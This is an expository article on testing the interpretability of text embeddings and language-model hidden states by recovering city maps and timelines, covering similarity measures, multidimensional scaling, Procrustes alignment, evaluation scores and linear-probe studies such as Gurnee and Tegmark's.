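# Recovering maps and timelines from text embeddings as a test of interpretability

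## Embeddings, known coordinates and the scores that compare them

An embedding is a list of numbers that a computer model uses to represent a word, a name or a longer text. The list is the same length however long the text is, usually a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. A program can therefore treat every text as a point in a space with that many dimensions and measure the distance between two points. Search engines, document clustering and the retrieval systems that feed passages to chatbots all rely on such measurements. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 150 text embedding models have been released in recent years.

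No single number in an embedding has an obvious meaning, so researchers use recovery tests to learn what the arrangement of the vectors preserves. They start with known facts, such as where cities lie or the order of years, and embed the names. They then try to rebuild the map or timeline from the vectors and score the result against the known locations or dates.

"Interpretability" here means only that people can read a known structure from the vectors. *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the study of how embeddings are arranged in space as a contribution to interpretability. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the word to mean explaining why a model gave two texts a particular similarity score. Neither sense covers how the model computes its answers. Researchers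 may decode a fact from a model that doesn't use it, as Gurnee and Tegmark warn about their own maps in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023).

### Static vectors, hidden states and text embeddings

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. GloVe, a widely used set, covers 400,000 words with 300 numbers each. The vector does not change with context, so *sharp* has the same one whether it describes a pain or a suit, an example from *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026). For a name of several words, researchers usually average the word vectors, which discards their order. London in England and London in Ontario share a vector unless researchers add the province.

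A language model such as Llama-2 computes new vectors for each text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers that mix in information from other tokens. The vector at one layer and one token is called a hidden state; in the smallest Llama-2 model it has 4,096 numbers. A place name therefore has dozens of vectors, and researchers must choose which to use. Gurnee and Tegmark used the last token of the name, while Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, averaged over all its tokens. The choice matters a lot in the early layers. Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, splits 97% of the names in Barenholtz's study into more than one token, so before the first layer, the last token's vector represents only the end of each of those names.

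A text embedding model returns one vector per text, and customers of a commercial model see nothing else. Most such models start life as language models. A pooling step first reduces the hidden states to a single vector, either by averaging them or by keeping the last one (*Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) also tried a special end marker, which did worse than the last token). Contrastive training follows. The trainer shows the model a text $x$, a text $y^+$ that belongs with it, such as the passage that answers a question, and $N$ texts $y_i^-$ that do not, and adjusts the model to lower

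$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,y^+)/T}}{e^{s(x,y^+)/T} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(x,y_i^-)/T}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings and $T$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls as the matching text moves closer and the others move away. Nothing in it refers to latitude or to dates. If a map turns up in the output, it presumably got there because texts about neighbouring places resemble one another, or because the underlying language model already had it.

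### Cosine similarity

The similarity $s$ is normally cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance equals $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so ranking pairs by highest cosine gives the same order as ranking them by shortest distance.

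Two texts with a high cosine similarity can differ in meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a pair of long sentences about grants that differ only in the words "very well" and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove that for some linear models the cosines are not unique, which makes the "similarities" arbitrary.

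The choice of similarity measure matters more for some models than for others. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared nineteen measures on nineteen models. The best alternative to cosine improved rank correlation with the reference labels by only 0.001 on the ten models whose vectors spread evenly over many directions, but by 0.055 on the nine whose variance is concentrated in a few. Most models with contrastive training were in the first group, and most plain language models were in the second. Parupudi scored sentence pairs, not maps, but the result is a reason to be more cautious about cosine distances between hidden states than between the outputs of a text embedding model.

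### The steps of a recovery test

1. Choose items with known coordinates.
2. Embed their names.
3. Recover a position for each item from its vector.
4. Align the recovered positions with the true ones.
5. Score the match.

The choice of dataset limits what a result can show. Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset has 39,585 places and leaves out any whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 page views over three years, so their map covers places that people read about. The "known" coordinates are also approximate. *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle GPS coordinates, uses a gazetteer with a single point for each city, however wide the city is, and acknowledges that its data favour urban areas and omit deserts and the poles.

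Studies differ in step 3. In recovery without labels, the researcher gives the distances between embeddings to a dimensionality-reduction method such as multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that their distances match as well as possible. This method uses no true coordinates. The resulting map may have north at the bottom, so the researcher then applies Procrustes alignment, which rotates, flips, shifts and scales the whole map. In two dimensions, the alignment has four numbers to adjust, plus the choice of whether to flip.

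Recovery with labels uses true coordinates to find the map itself. A linear probe is a regression that learns from some places to predict the latitude and longitude of others. On the smallest Llama-2 model, it has 4,096 adjustable weights per coordinate, and fitting them also aligns the map with the true coordinates. Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, also used labels. They fitted a linear transformation from the word vectors to the real positions of cities and measured the remaining deviation. A seed axis needs far fewer labels. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, drew one from two pairs of places at opposite extremes and ranked the other places along it.

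Recovering a map without labels is the stricter test of how the space is organised, for a reason that Gurnee and Tegmark raise against their own probes. Suppose a model held no information about where countries lie, only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, all at right angles to one another. A probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude, add up the results and put every city at the centre of its country. The map would look good, but its geometry would come from the labels. Multidimensional scaling could not recover a map from the same vectors. If each feature is a vector of length one, every country lies exactly $\sqrt{2}$ from every other, so France is as far from Belgium as from Japan. A map that appears without labels is therefore evidence that geography shapes the distances themselves.

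A failure without labels is much weaker evidence, because cities also differ in language, size and fame, and any of these may affect the distance between two vectors more than location does. Chen and colleagues tried both methods on two small language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Distances between the models' country vectors tracked real distances only loosely, with an average rank correlation of about 0.2, which they do not regard as conclusive. Linear probes on the same models put the major cities of four countries in roughly the right places. The vectors therefore contained location information, but it did not dominate the distances between them. Readers can see this only if a study reports both scores, as *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026) does for vectors of satellite images.

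### The scores

For predicted coordinates the usual score is R², the share of variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean of the true values. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. Researchers compute R² on held-out items, which were not used to train the probe, because a regression with thousands of weights can closely fit almost any training data. Held-out R² can fall below zero, and it did for every set of vectors that Barenholtz tested on continents missing from the training data.

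Kendall's τ looks only at order. Take every pair of items and count the concordant pairs $C$, which the prediction puts in the right order, and the discordant pairs $D$, which it reverses. For $n$ items without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

which runs from −1 for a full reversal to 1 for a perfect ordering.

An invented example with five cities and rounded latitudes shows how the scores behave.

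| City | True latitude | Predicted latitude | Error in degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helsinki | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Paris | 49 | 52 | 3 |
| Cairo | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Nairobi | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| Cape Town | −34 | −20 | 14 |

The squared errors add up to 366. The squared distances of the true latitudes from their mean of 20.8 add up to about 5,895, so R² is 1 − 366/5,895, or about 0.94. Only one of the ten pairs of cities, Helsinki and Paris, is in the wrong order, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Despite these high scores, the mean error is 7.6 degrees, or about 845 km at roughly 111 km per degree, and Cape Town is more than 1,500 km out of place.

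R² can be high despite errors of this size because it measures errors relative to the spread of the cities, which span 94 degrees of latitude. With the same errors on five European cities at 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40 degrees, R² would drop to −0.46 and τ to 0. Because τ measures only order, a model that halved every latitude in the table would get a perfect τ, even with an R² of 0.66 and a mean error above 1,900 km.

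Recovery without labels needs a score that works before any alignment, usually the rank correlation of pairwise distances. The researcher lists the distance between every two embeddings and the distance on the ground between the same two places, ranks both lists and correlates the ranks. *Location-Aware Language Models via Secondary Embeddings* (2026) scores place names this way. Rotating or reflecting a map doesn't change its distances, so the embeddings don't have to be aligned with the map first. However, the score compares only the order of the distances. In one test in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), the rank correlation was close to 1, but the evidence was against a match in the distances themselves.

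Median error in kilometres is the easiest score to picture: half the predictions land closer to the true place than this, and half land farther away. It can disagree sharply with R². On one set of held-out places, Barenholtz gives these results for latitude and longitude:

| Vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static vectors of Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
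| Pythia-2.8B hidden states | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B hidden states | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

The first two rows tie on R², though the median error in one is twice that in the other. This is probably because R² squares each error, so a few very large errors affect it heavily, while the median does not depend on how large they are. Gurnee and Tegmark point out a weakness of measuring error in kilometres, which is that an error of 500 km matters far more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. They therefore add a "proximity error", the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to the true location than the prediction for the right place is.

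### The longitude seam

Unlike latitude, longitude wraps around, and its numbering jumps from 180° to −180° at the 180th meridian, in the Pacific. Two points on the equator at 179° and −179° are two degrees apart, about 220 km, but their longitudes differ numerically by 358. If a probe predicts −179° for a place at 179°, the mistake is small, but R² is calculated from the squared difference of 358 degrees, which adds as much error as nearly 1,300 misses of ten degrees each. Chen and colleagues object to squared error for this reason, and also because a degree of longitude shrinks towards the poles, from 111 km at the equator to about 56 km at 60° north.

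Their remedy is to measure error on the sphere with the haversine formula. For latitudes $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, longitudes that differ by $\Delta\lambda$, and an Earth of radius $r$, the distance is

$$d = 2r \arcsin \sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\varphi_2 - \varphi_1}{2} + \cos\varphi_1 \cos\varphi_2 \sin^2\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2}}$$

The jump in longitude at 180° doesn't affect the great-circle distance, because the haversine formula uses the sine of half the longitude difference. The sine of 179° equals the sine of 1°, so a difference of 358° gives the same 220 km as a difference of 2°.

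The other way out is to stop predicting longitude and predict a point on a globe:

$$(\cos\varphi\cos\lambda,\ \cos\varphi\sin\lambda,\ \sin\varphi)$$

*CartoVec* (2026), a model that turns coordinates into embeddings, converts its input in this way to avoid the jump at the 180th meridian. The forum post *There is a globe in your LLM* uses the same conversion for probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reports an average error of 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. This probably understates the error, because the post's author first removed about 7,000 of 40,000 landmarks for which the model could not name the country. Numbering the months 1 to 12 creates a similar jump, because December and January are eleven apart although they are consecutive.

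## Drawing a map from distances: multidimensional scaling of city names

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, drew a map of the United States from newspaper text without using coordinates. They wanted to know whether people could pick up geography from reading about other things. A commenter on the 2024 forum post *There is a globe in your LLM* cited their paper as a reason to expect a similar globe from much simpler models.

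### From newspaper text to similarities

Louwerse and Zwaan took random samples of three to five million words each from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* from 1994 to 1996, and chose 50 large US cities. They hypothesised that newspapers discuss neighbouring cities together. In samples of this size, even Memphis and Nashville may never appear in the same paragraph, so simply counting how often two names share one is not a reliable test.

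Latent semantic analysis (LSA) can give two cities similar vectors even if they never share a paragraph, provided the same other words occur around them. It starts with a table $A$ that has a row for every word and a column for every paragraph, 53,263 by 35,299 for the *New York Times*. Each cell holds a weighted count of the word in that paragraph. A singular value decomposition splits the table into three matrices, $A = U\Sigma V^\top$, and the researcher keeps only the 300 largest singular values in $\Sigma$. Each word then has a vector of 300 numbers, which makes LSA an early kind of static word embedding.

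The cosines between the 50 city vectors are noisy. New York and New Orleans have a cosine of 0.88, presumably because both names contain "new". New York also has a cosine of 0.46 with "new car".

### Classical multidimensional scaling

Louwerse and Zwaan turned the similarities into a map using ALSCAL, a version of multidimensional scaling that adjusts the positions step by step until the fit stops improving. The classical version needs only one calculation and is easier to follow.

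For two points $x_i$ and $x_j$, the squared distance is

$$d_{ij}^2 = \|x_i\|^2 + \|x_j\|^2 - 2\,x_i \cdot x_j$$

The dot products $x_i \cdot x_j$ are enough to reconstruct the points, so the method has to remove the other two terms. It does this by "double centring": from each squared distance, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the mean of the whole table. Multiplying by −½ leaves the dot products, measured from the centre of the points. In matrix form,

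$$B = -\tfrac{1}{2} J D^2 J, \qquad J = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $D^2$ is the table of squared distances (each entry squared separately), $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. The last step is to find the eigenvectors of $B$ with the largest eigenvalues and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first gives every point's horizontal coordinate and the second its vertical one.

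Take three towns on a straight road, at kilometres 0, 3 and 9. The distances between them are 3, 6 and 9, so

$$D^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 9 & 81 \\ 9 & 0 & 36 \\ 81 & 36 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 4 & -20 \\ 4 & 1 & -5 \\ -20 & -5 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The row means of $D^2$ are 30, 15 and 39, and the overall mean is 28. The entry of $B$ for the first two towns is −½(9 − 30 − 15 + 28) = 4. $B$ has only one non-zero eigenvalue, 42, so the towns fit on a line. The unit eigenvector times √42 is (−4, −1, 5), and these positions have the right gaps of 3 and 6. The positions (4, 1, −5) fit equally well, because distances don't determine which end of the road is which.

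Distances between embeddings rarely fit neatly on a plane. In Louwerse and Zwaan's data, the two-dimensional maps accounted for 51% to 62% of the variance in the scaled distances.

### Procrustes alignment and the number of points

To compare (−4, −1, 5) with the true positions, (0, 3, 9), the researcher has to add 4 to each number. The mirror image, (4, 1, −5), has to be flipped first. Embeddings have no natural orientation either. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) that training losses usually depend only on distances or dot products, so rotating or mirroring the whole set of embeddings leaves the loss unchanged.

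Procrustes alignment finds the best rotation or reflection directly. Centre both maps on zero, put the recovered points in the columns of $X$ and the true ones in the columns of $Y$, and look for

$$Q^\star = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|QX - Y\|_F$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The solution comes from another singular value decomposition: if $YX^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$, then $Q^\star = UV^\top$. A single scale factor can follow. Maystre and colleagues prove that good agreement in the dot products guarantees a good alignment. In two dimensions, if the dot products of the two maps differ by at most $\delta$ (root mean square), the mean squared gap between matched points after rotation is at most $2\delta$.

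The alignment uses the true positions, however, and with few points it can make a worthless map look good. Louwerse and Zwaan scored their maps with bidimensional regression, which shifts, rotates and scales one map to fit another and reports a correlation $r$ between 0 and 1. Any two points fit any other two perfectly. For unrelated points scattered at random (normally distributed) on both maps, the average $r$ is:

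| Number of points | Average $r$ by chance |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.13 |

Allowing a flip as well raises these values. Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012) got the same answer by simulation in *The Chinese Route Argument*, where 1,000 random pairings of 48 cities gave an average $r$ of 0.13.

### How good the newspaper maps were

In all three newspapers, the first dimension of the map correlated with longitude and the second with latitude.

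| Newspaper | Longitude | Latitude | Bidimensional $r$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

All nine correlations are statistically significant, but the maps are poor. They account for at most 28% of the variance (the square of the bidimensional $r$), and the *New York Times* map accounts for 8%. City size was much easier to recover. The number of times a newspaper named a city correlated with the city's population, with coefficients between 0.61 and 0.85.

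Louwerse and Zwaan worried that the maps might come from newspaper format. Stories often open with a city followed by its state, so Memphis and Nashville could look similar just because "Tennessee" follows both. So they repeated the test on a trillion words of web text, counting how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other. The bidimensional $r$ was 0.32, so neither newspaper format nor LSA can fully explain the maps. The web corpus was about 250,000 times larger than the newspaper samples, which shows how much LSA gains from indirect associations.

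They also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the same cities on a sheet of paper. The students' average positions correlated with true longitude at 0.81 and latitude at 0.83, far better than the newspapers on almost every comparison. But their bidimensional $r$ was only 0.56, not significantly better than any of the newspapers. This may be because the students had to fit the United States, which is much wider than it is tall, into a square, and a single scale factor cannot undo that distortion. The later claim by Louwerse and colleagues that the text estimates were "on par with human performance" therefore depends heavily on which score is used.

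Small samples also weaken another of the 2009 conclusions. Louwerse and Zwaan split the cities by how often each newspaper named them and reported better maps for the frequent ones ($r$ between 0.41 and 0.66) than for the rare ones (0.20 to 0.49). But the frequent groups had only five to seven cities, for which chance gives an average $r$ of 0.37 to 0.46. The rare groups had 33 to 40 cities and a chance level of about 0.15. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence that frequent mentions improve a map.

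### China, the Middle East and Middle-earth

Louwerse and colleagues repeated the procedure in two other languages. A collection of Chinese books on history, philosophy, economics and other subjects gave an $r$ of 0.57 for 48 Chinese cities. A collection of Arabic books and news gave 0.53 for 50 cities in the Middle East. Both are well above the chance level of 0.13.

The east-west axis of the Arabic map, its second dimension, seems to come almost entirely from separating Iran from the other countries. In the published table of positions, all 19 Iranian cities have positive values on this dimension and the other 31 cities have negative ones. The dimension correlates with longitude at 0.57. In a recalculation from the table, a yes-or-no label for "in Iran" correlates with longitude at 0.54 for the same cities, because Iran lies east of most of the other cities. Within Iran, the correlation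 between the second dimension and longitude is close to zero. Ardabil and Kerman, for example, are about 1,200 km apart but have almost the same position on the map.

People can't have learned the geography of a fictional world by travelling through it. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that word co-occurrences in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted the longitude and latitude of cities in Middle-earth. People who had read Tolkien's texts and people who had memorised a map placed the cities very similarly, but the estimates from word co-occurrences matched the readers' placements better than the map group's.

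None of these experiments shows which property of the text produces the map. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, tested this with artificial text. They invented three maps of 20 cities each and generated corpora of 10,000 statements, such as "A is north of B" or "A is near to B". Every pair of cities occurred equally often in some corpora, while nearby pairs occurred more often than distant ones in others. They trained four standard word-vector and co-occurrence methods, including LSA and GloVe, on each corpus.

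When nearby pairs occurred more often, 23 of the 24 maps matched the original significantly, with $r$ between 0.67 and 1.00. When all pairs occurred equally often, only two of 24 did, even though half of these corpora included explicit compass directions. The other 22 had $r$ values of up to 0.47, which was not significant with 20 points. (Avery and colleagues used a more flexible fit than the one in the table above, so their chance level is higher.) The standard methods mostly captured how often cities occurred together rather than the content of the sentences about them, and this dependence has a mathematical explanation. A different model, which stores each sentence and compares contexts only at retrieval, did recover the maps from evenly sampled text.

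### City positions as a benchmark for word vectors

Louwerse used maps to study language and people. Konkol and Brychcín turned them into a way of ranking word embeddings. Their linear transformation $T$ from the word vectors $X$ to points $Y$ on a globe minimises

$$\|XT - Y\|^2 + \alpha\|T\|^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. The penalty is very important because with 300-dimensional vectors $T$ has 900 weights, while the 124 training cities provide only 372 coordinates. The score is the distance along the Earth's surface between predicted and true positions for 316 other cities.

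| Word vectors | Mean error | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSA | 1,437 km | 1,159 km |
| FastText | 1,686 km | 1,429 km |
| Skip-gram, five-word window | 1,985 km | 1,642 km |
| GloVe, trained on 6 billion words | 2,604 km | 2,116 km |
| Random placement | 10,007 km | 10,007 km |

LSA, by far the oldest method in the table, did best. Training GloVe on 840 billion words reduced its mean error to 2,044 km, but it still did worse than LSA trained on Wikipedia. This may be because LSA uses the documents a word occurs in, while the other methods use a few words on either side. Skip-gram and GloVe perform similarly on the usual tests of word similarity, so the map test measures something that those tests don't.

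For most of the embeddings, about 90% of cities were within 2,500 km of their true locations. The extreme errors came mainly from ambiguous names. For example, the basketball player Kobe Bryant overshadows the city of Kobe, and Otto von Bismarck overshadows Bismarck, North Dakota. Konkol and Brychcín found no clear relation between a city's error and how often it is mentioned in Wikipedia, which is another reason to doubt the frequency effect in the newspaper maps.

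### A circle of human values

The method of Louwerse and Zwaan also works on modern text embedding models, and on structures other than maps. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a questionnaire about personal values. The questionnaire has 57 statements, such as "It is important to him/her to have a good time", with three for each of 19 values. It is based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which the values form a circle. Compatible values such as achievement and power are side by side, and conflicting ones such as conformity and self-direction are on opposite sides. Multidimensional scaling of people's answers from 49 countries produces this circle.

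Pellert and colleagues embedded the statements instead of asking people to rate them. They averaged the three vectors for each value, correlated the 19 averages and scaled the correlations to two dimensions. After a Procrustes alignment with the human circle, they calculated a congruence coefficient for each dimension, the cosine between the two maps' coordinates on that dimension. The best of five models, Linq-Embed-Mistral, scored 0.88 and 0.82. By the usual convention, 0.85 to 0.94 counts as "fair" similarity, so the second value is just below that range.

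| Model | First dimension | Second dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gemini embedding | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Jina v3 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| KaLM mini | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| mpnet-personality | 0.53 | 0.26 |

To rule out chance, Pellert and colleagues aligned random sets of 1,000 vectors, for which the expected congruence is about 0.04. This baseline is too lenient for a map of 19 points, where a rotation and a possible flip give a congruence of roughly 0.27 by chance. The top two models score far above 0.27, but the second dimension of mpnet-personality does not, although its developers had trained it specifically on personality questionnaires.

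Before doing any of this, Pellert and colleagues subtracted the average of all 57 embeddings from each one, because raw embeddings of questionnaire items almost never correlate negatively, even when the items express opposite attitudes. The items share features of wording and style, which push their vectors in a common direction. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), changes it to −1. On a separate personality questionnaire, subtracting the average widened the range of correlations from 0.23 to 0.92 for Linq-Embed-Mistral.

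It is less clear how much the subtraction helped to recover the circle. Vectors with their average removed add up to zero, so some correlations must be negative whatever the items mean. The subtraction also leaves straight-line distances unchanged (the two vectors in the example are 2 apart before and after), so classical scaling of those distances would draw the same map with or without it. Pellert and colleagues scaled correlations, which do change, but their ordinal version of the method uses only the order of the dissimilarities. The subtraction could therefore have improved the circle only by changing how pairs of values rank by similarity. They give no congruence scores for embeddings without the subtraction, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

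The correlations between values before scaling are better evidence that the treated embeddings carry the right structure. Across all 171 pairs of values, they correlate with the human ones at 0.74, which accounts for 55% of the variance. However, the questionnaire is freely available online, and the models may have had both its items and Schwartz's theory in their training data. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since they never told the models what structure they were looking for, but an embedding model could reflect a published theory without that hint.

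## Reading latitude and longitude from a language model with linear probes

Most studies of geography in language models use linear probes, which can find a map even if it has little effect on the distances between vectors. In an early study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) compared five small language models with Word2Vec, a static word embedding from 2013, and found that the language models did hardly any better.

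### Small language models against Word2Vec

Liétard and colleagues took 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants and placed each name in short sentences such as "She moved to X". They averaged the hidden states of the last four layers and trained two probes on 80% of the cities. One was a linear regression and the other a small neural network. These are the mean errors on the remaining cities, in kilometres:

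| Vectors | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT-base | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| BERT-large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa-base | 4,148 | 4,278 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |
| Control (shuffled coordinates) | 6,870–7,070 | 7,825–8,057 |

For the control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities so that there was nothing to learn. All the models did much better than this control, but their predictions were only accurate enough to find roughly the right continent. BERT-large with the linear probe was the only language model to beat Word2Vec. Comparing the language models with Word2Vec is somewhat unfair, because Word2Vec was trained on 150 billion words of news and BERT on about 3.3 billion.

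Liétard and colleagues mainly report the fraction by which a probe's error is lower than its control error, which is measured on shuffled coordinates. This score can mislead. For BERT-base, the neural network scores higher (0.48) than the linear probe (0.45) even though its error is 415 km larger, only because its control error is also much larger.

The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones, which suggested that text holds more geography than small models extract.

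### The design of Gurnee and Tegmark's study

Gurnee and Tegmark think the 2021 study probably found so little because its largest model had only 345 million parameters. They probed three Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion. Their claim that such models have "basic ingredients of a world model" started a dispute that continues today.

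They built six datasets, three of places and three of things with dates. The first three cover the whole world, the United States (including counties, zip codes and colleges) and New York City (schools, churches, stations and public housing). The other three contain historical figures with their year of death, from 1000 BC to 2000 AD; songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

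A probe can score well on test items just because it was trained on close relatives of them. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore kept all buildings of one New York complex, and all works by one creator, together in either the training or the test data. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset ended with a state or province, such as "Dallas County, Iowa". The probes used the hidden state of the last token, so Gurnee and Tegmark changed these names to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid ending on the state or province. This only partly solves the problem, since the hidden state of "County" also depends on earlier tokens, including "Iowa".

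For each layer, they put the hidden states of all $n$ names into a matrix $A$ with one row per name, and the true coordinates or dates into $Y$. The probe is a ridge regression:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

Konkol and Brychcín's transformation of word vectors has the same form, with $\lambda$ as the penalty on large weights. Suppose three towns have the values −1, 0 and 1 on a single feature, and their latitudes are 10 degrees below average, average and 10 degrees above. The formula gives a weight of $20/(2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0$, the weight is 10 and the fit is perfect. With $\lambda = 2$, the weight is 5, and the probe places the outer towns 5 degrees from the average instead of 10. The smaller weight makes the fit to these towns worse, but the penalty also limits how closely the probe can fit chance patterns in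 the training data.

Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training set. For each candidate value, this method predicts each training item with a probe fitted to all the others, then keeps the value with the lowest total squared error. Ridge regression doesn't require refitting the probe for each left-out item, because the error for item $i$ equals its error in the fit to the full training set divided by $1 - h_i$, where $h_i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $A(A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top$.

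### Accuracy by dataset, layer and model size

R² rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The table gives the held-out R² at 60% of the model's depth. Its last column comes from *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), which used the same names and split but no language model. Garg's regressions used only how often each sequence of two to four characters occurs in a name.

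| Dataset | Items | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Spelling only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Spelling alone explains 61% of the variance in world coordinates, partly because names like "Iowa's Dallas County" contain the location. The Llama-2 probes account for at least 70% of the remaining 39%, though a better way of reading the names than Garg's could lower this share. So the model must have learned most of the remaining information in training, though that information need not be specific to large language models, since Barenholtz found that static word vectors give much of the same map.

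Gurnee and Tegmark expected low scores for New York because most of the places are obscure, but they noted that the largest model did relatively well and suggested that sufficiently large models could form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg's result removes the support for this, because the 70B model's score falls within the 95% confidence interval for spelling (0.29 to 0.37) and the 7B model's score falls below it. Names of New York places often include a borough or a number, and larger models may simply make better use of these.

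The Pythia models scored much lower than the Llama-2 models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on less text, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2.

Nonlinear probes, small neural networks with 256 hidden units, should have done much better than ridge regression if the model stored location nonlinearly. In tests, they never improved R² by more than 0.02, and they did worse in nine of 18 comparisons.

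Adding a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before a name made almost no difference to the probes' scores, and neither did a hint that the place was in New York. Ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably, and writing names in capitals lowered them less. The only change that clearly helped was adding a full stop after a headline and reading the hidden state there instead of at the last word. This gave a better date, presumably because the model gathers information about a sentence at the full stop.

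To make memorisation harder, Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the $k$ largest principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most. This cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. As they added components, the rank correlation between predicted and true values rose quickly, while R² rose more slowly. A few strong directions are enough to put places roughly in order, but predicting their coordinates in degrees takes many more. The first components mostly separated different kinds of items, such as cities and buildings.

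### Held-out regions and kinds of place

Gurnee and Tegmark raised an objection that these results don't answer. The model might have only a yes-or-no feature for each country, and the probe might learn from its training data where each country is. To test this, they trained probes on data that excluded every place in one country, then used them to predict the locations of those places. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. In a second test they excluded one type of item, such as natural landmarks, to check whether the model had one latitude direction for cities and an unrelated one for lakes.

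The scores below are proximity errors for Llama-2-70B, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Region or period in training | Held out | Kind of item in training | Held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
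| Songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

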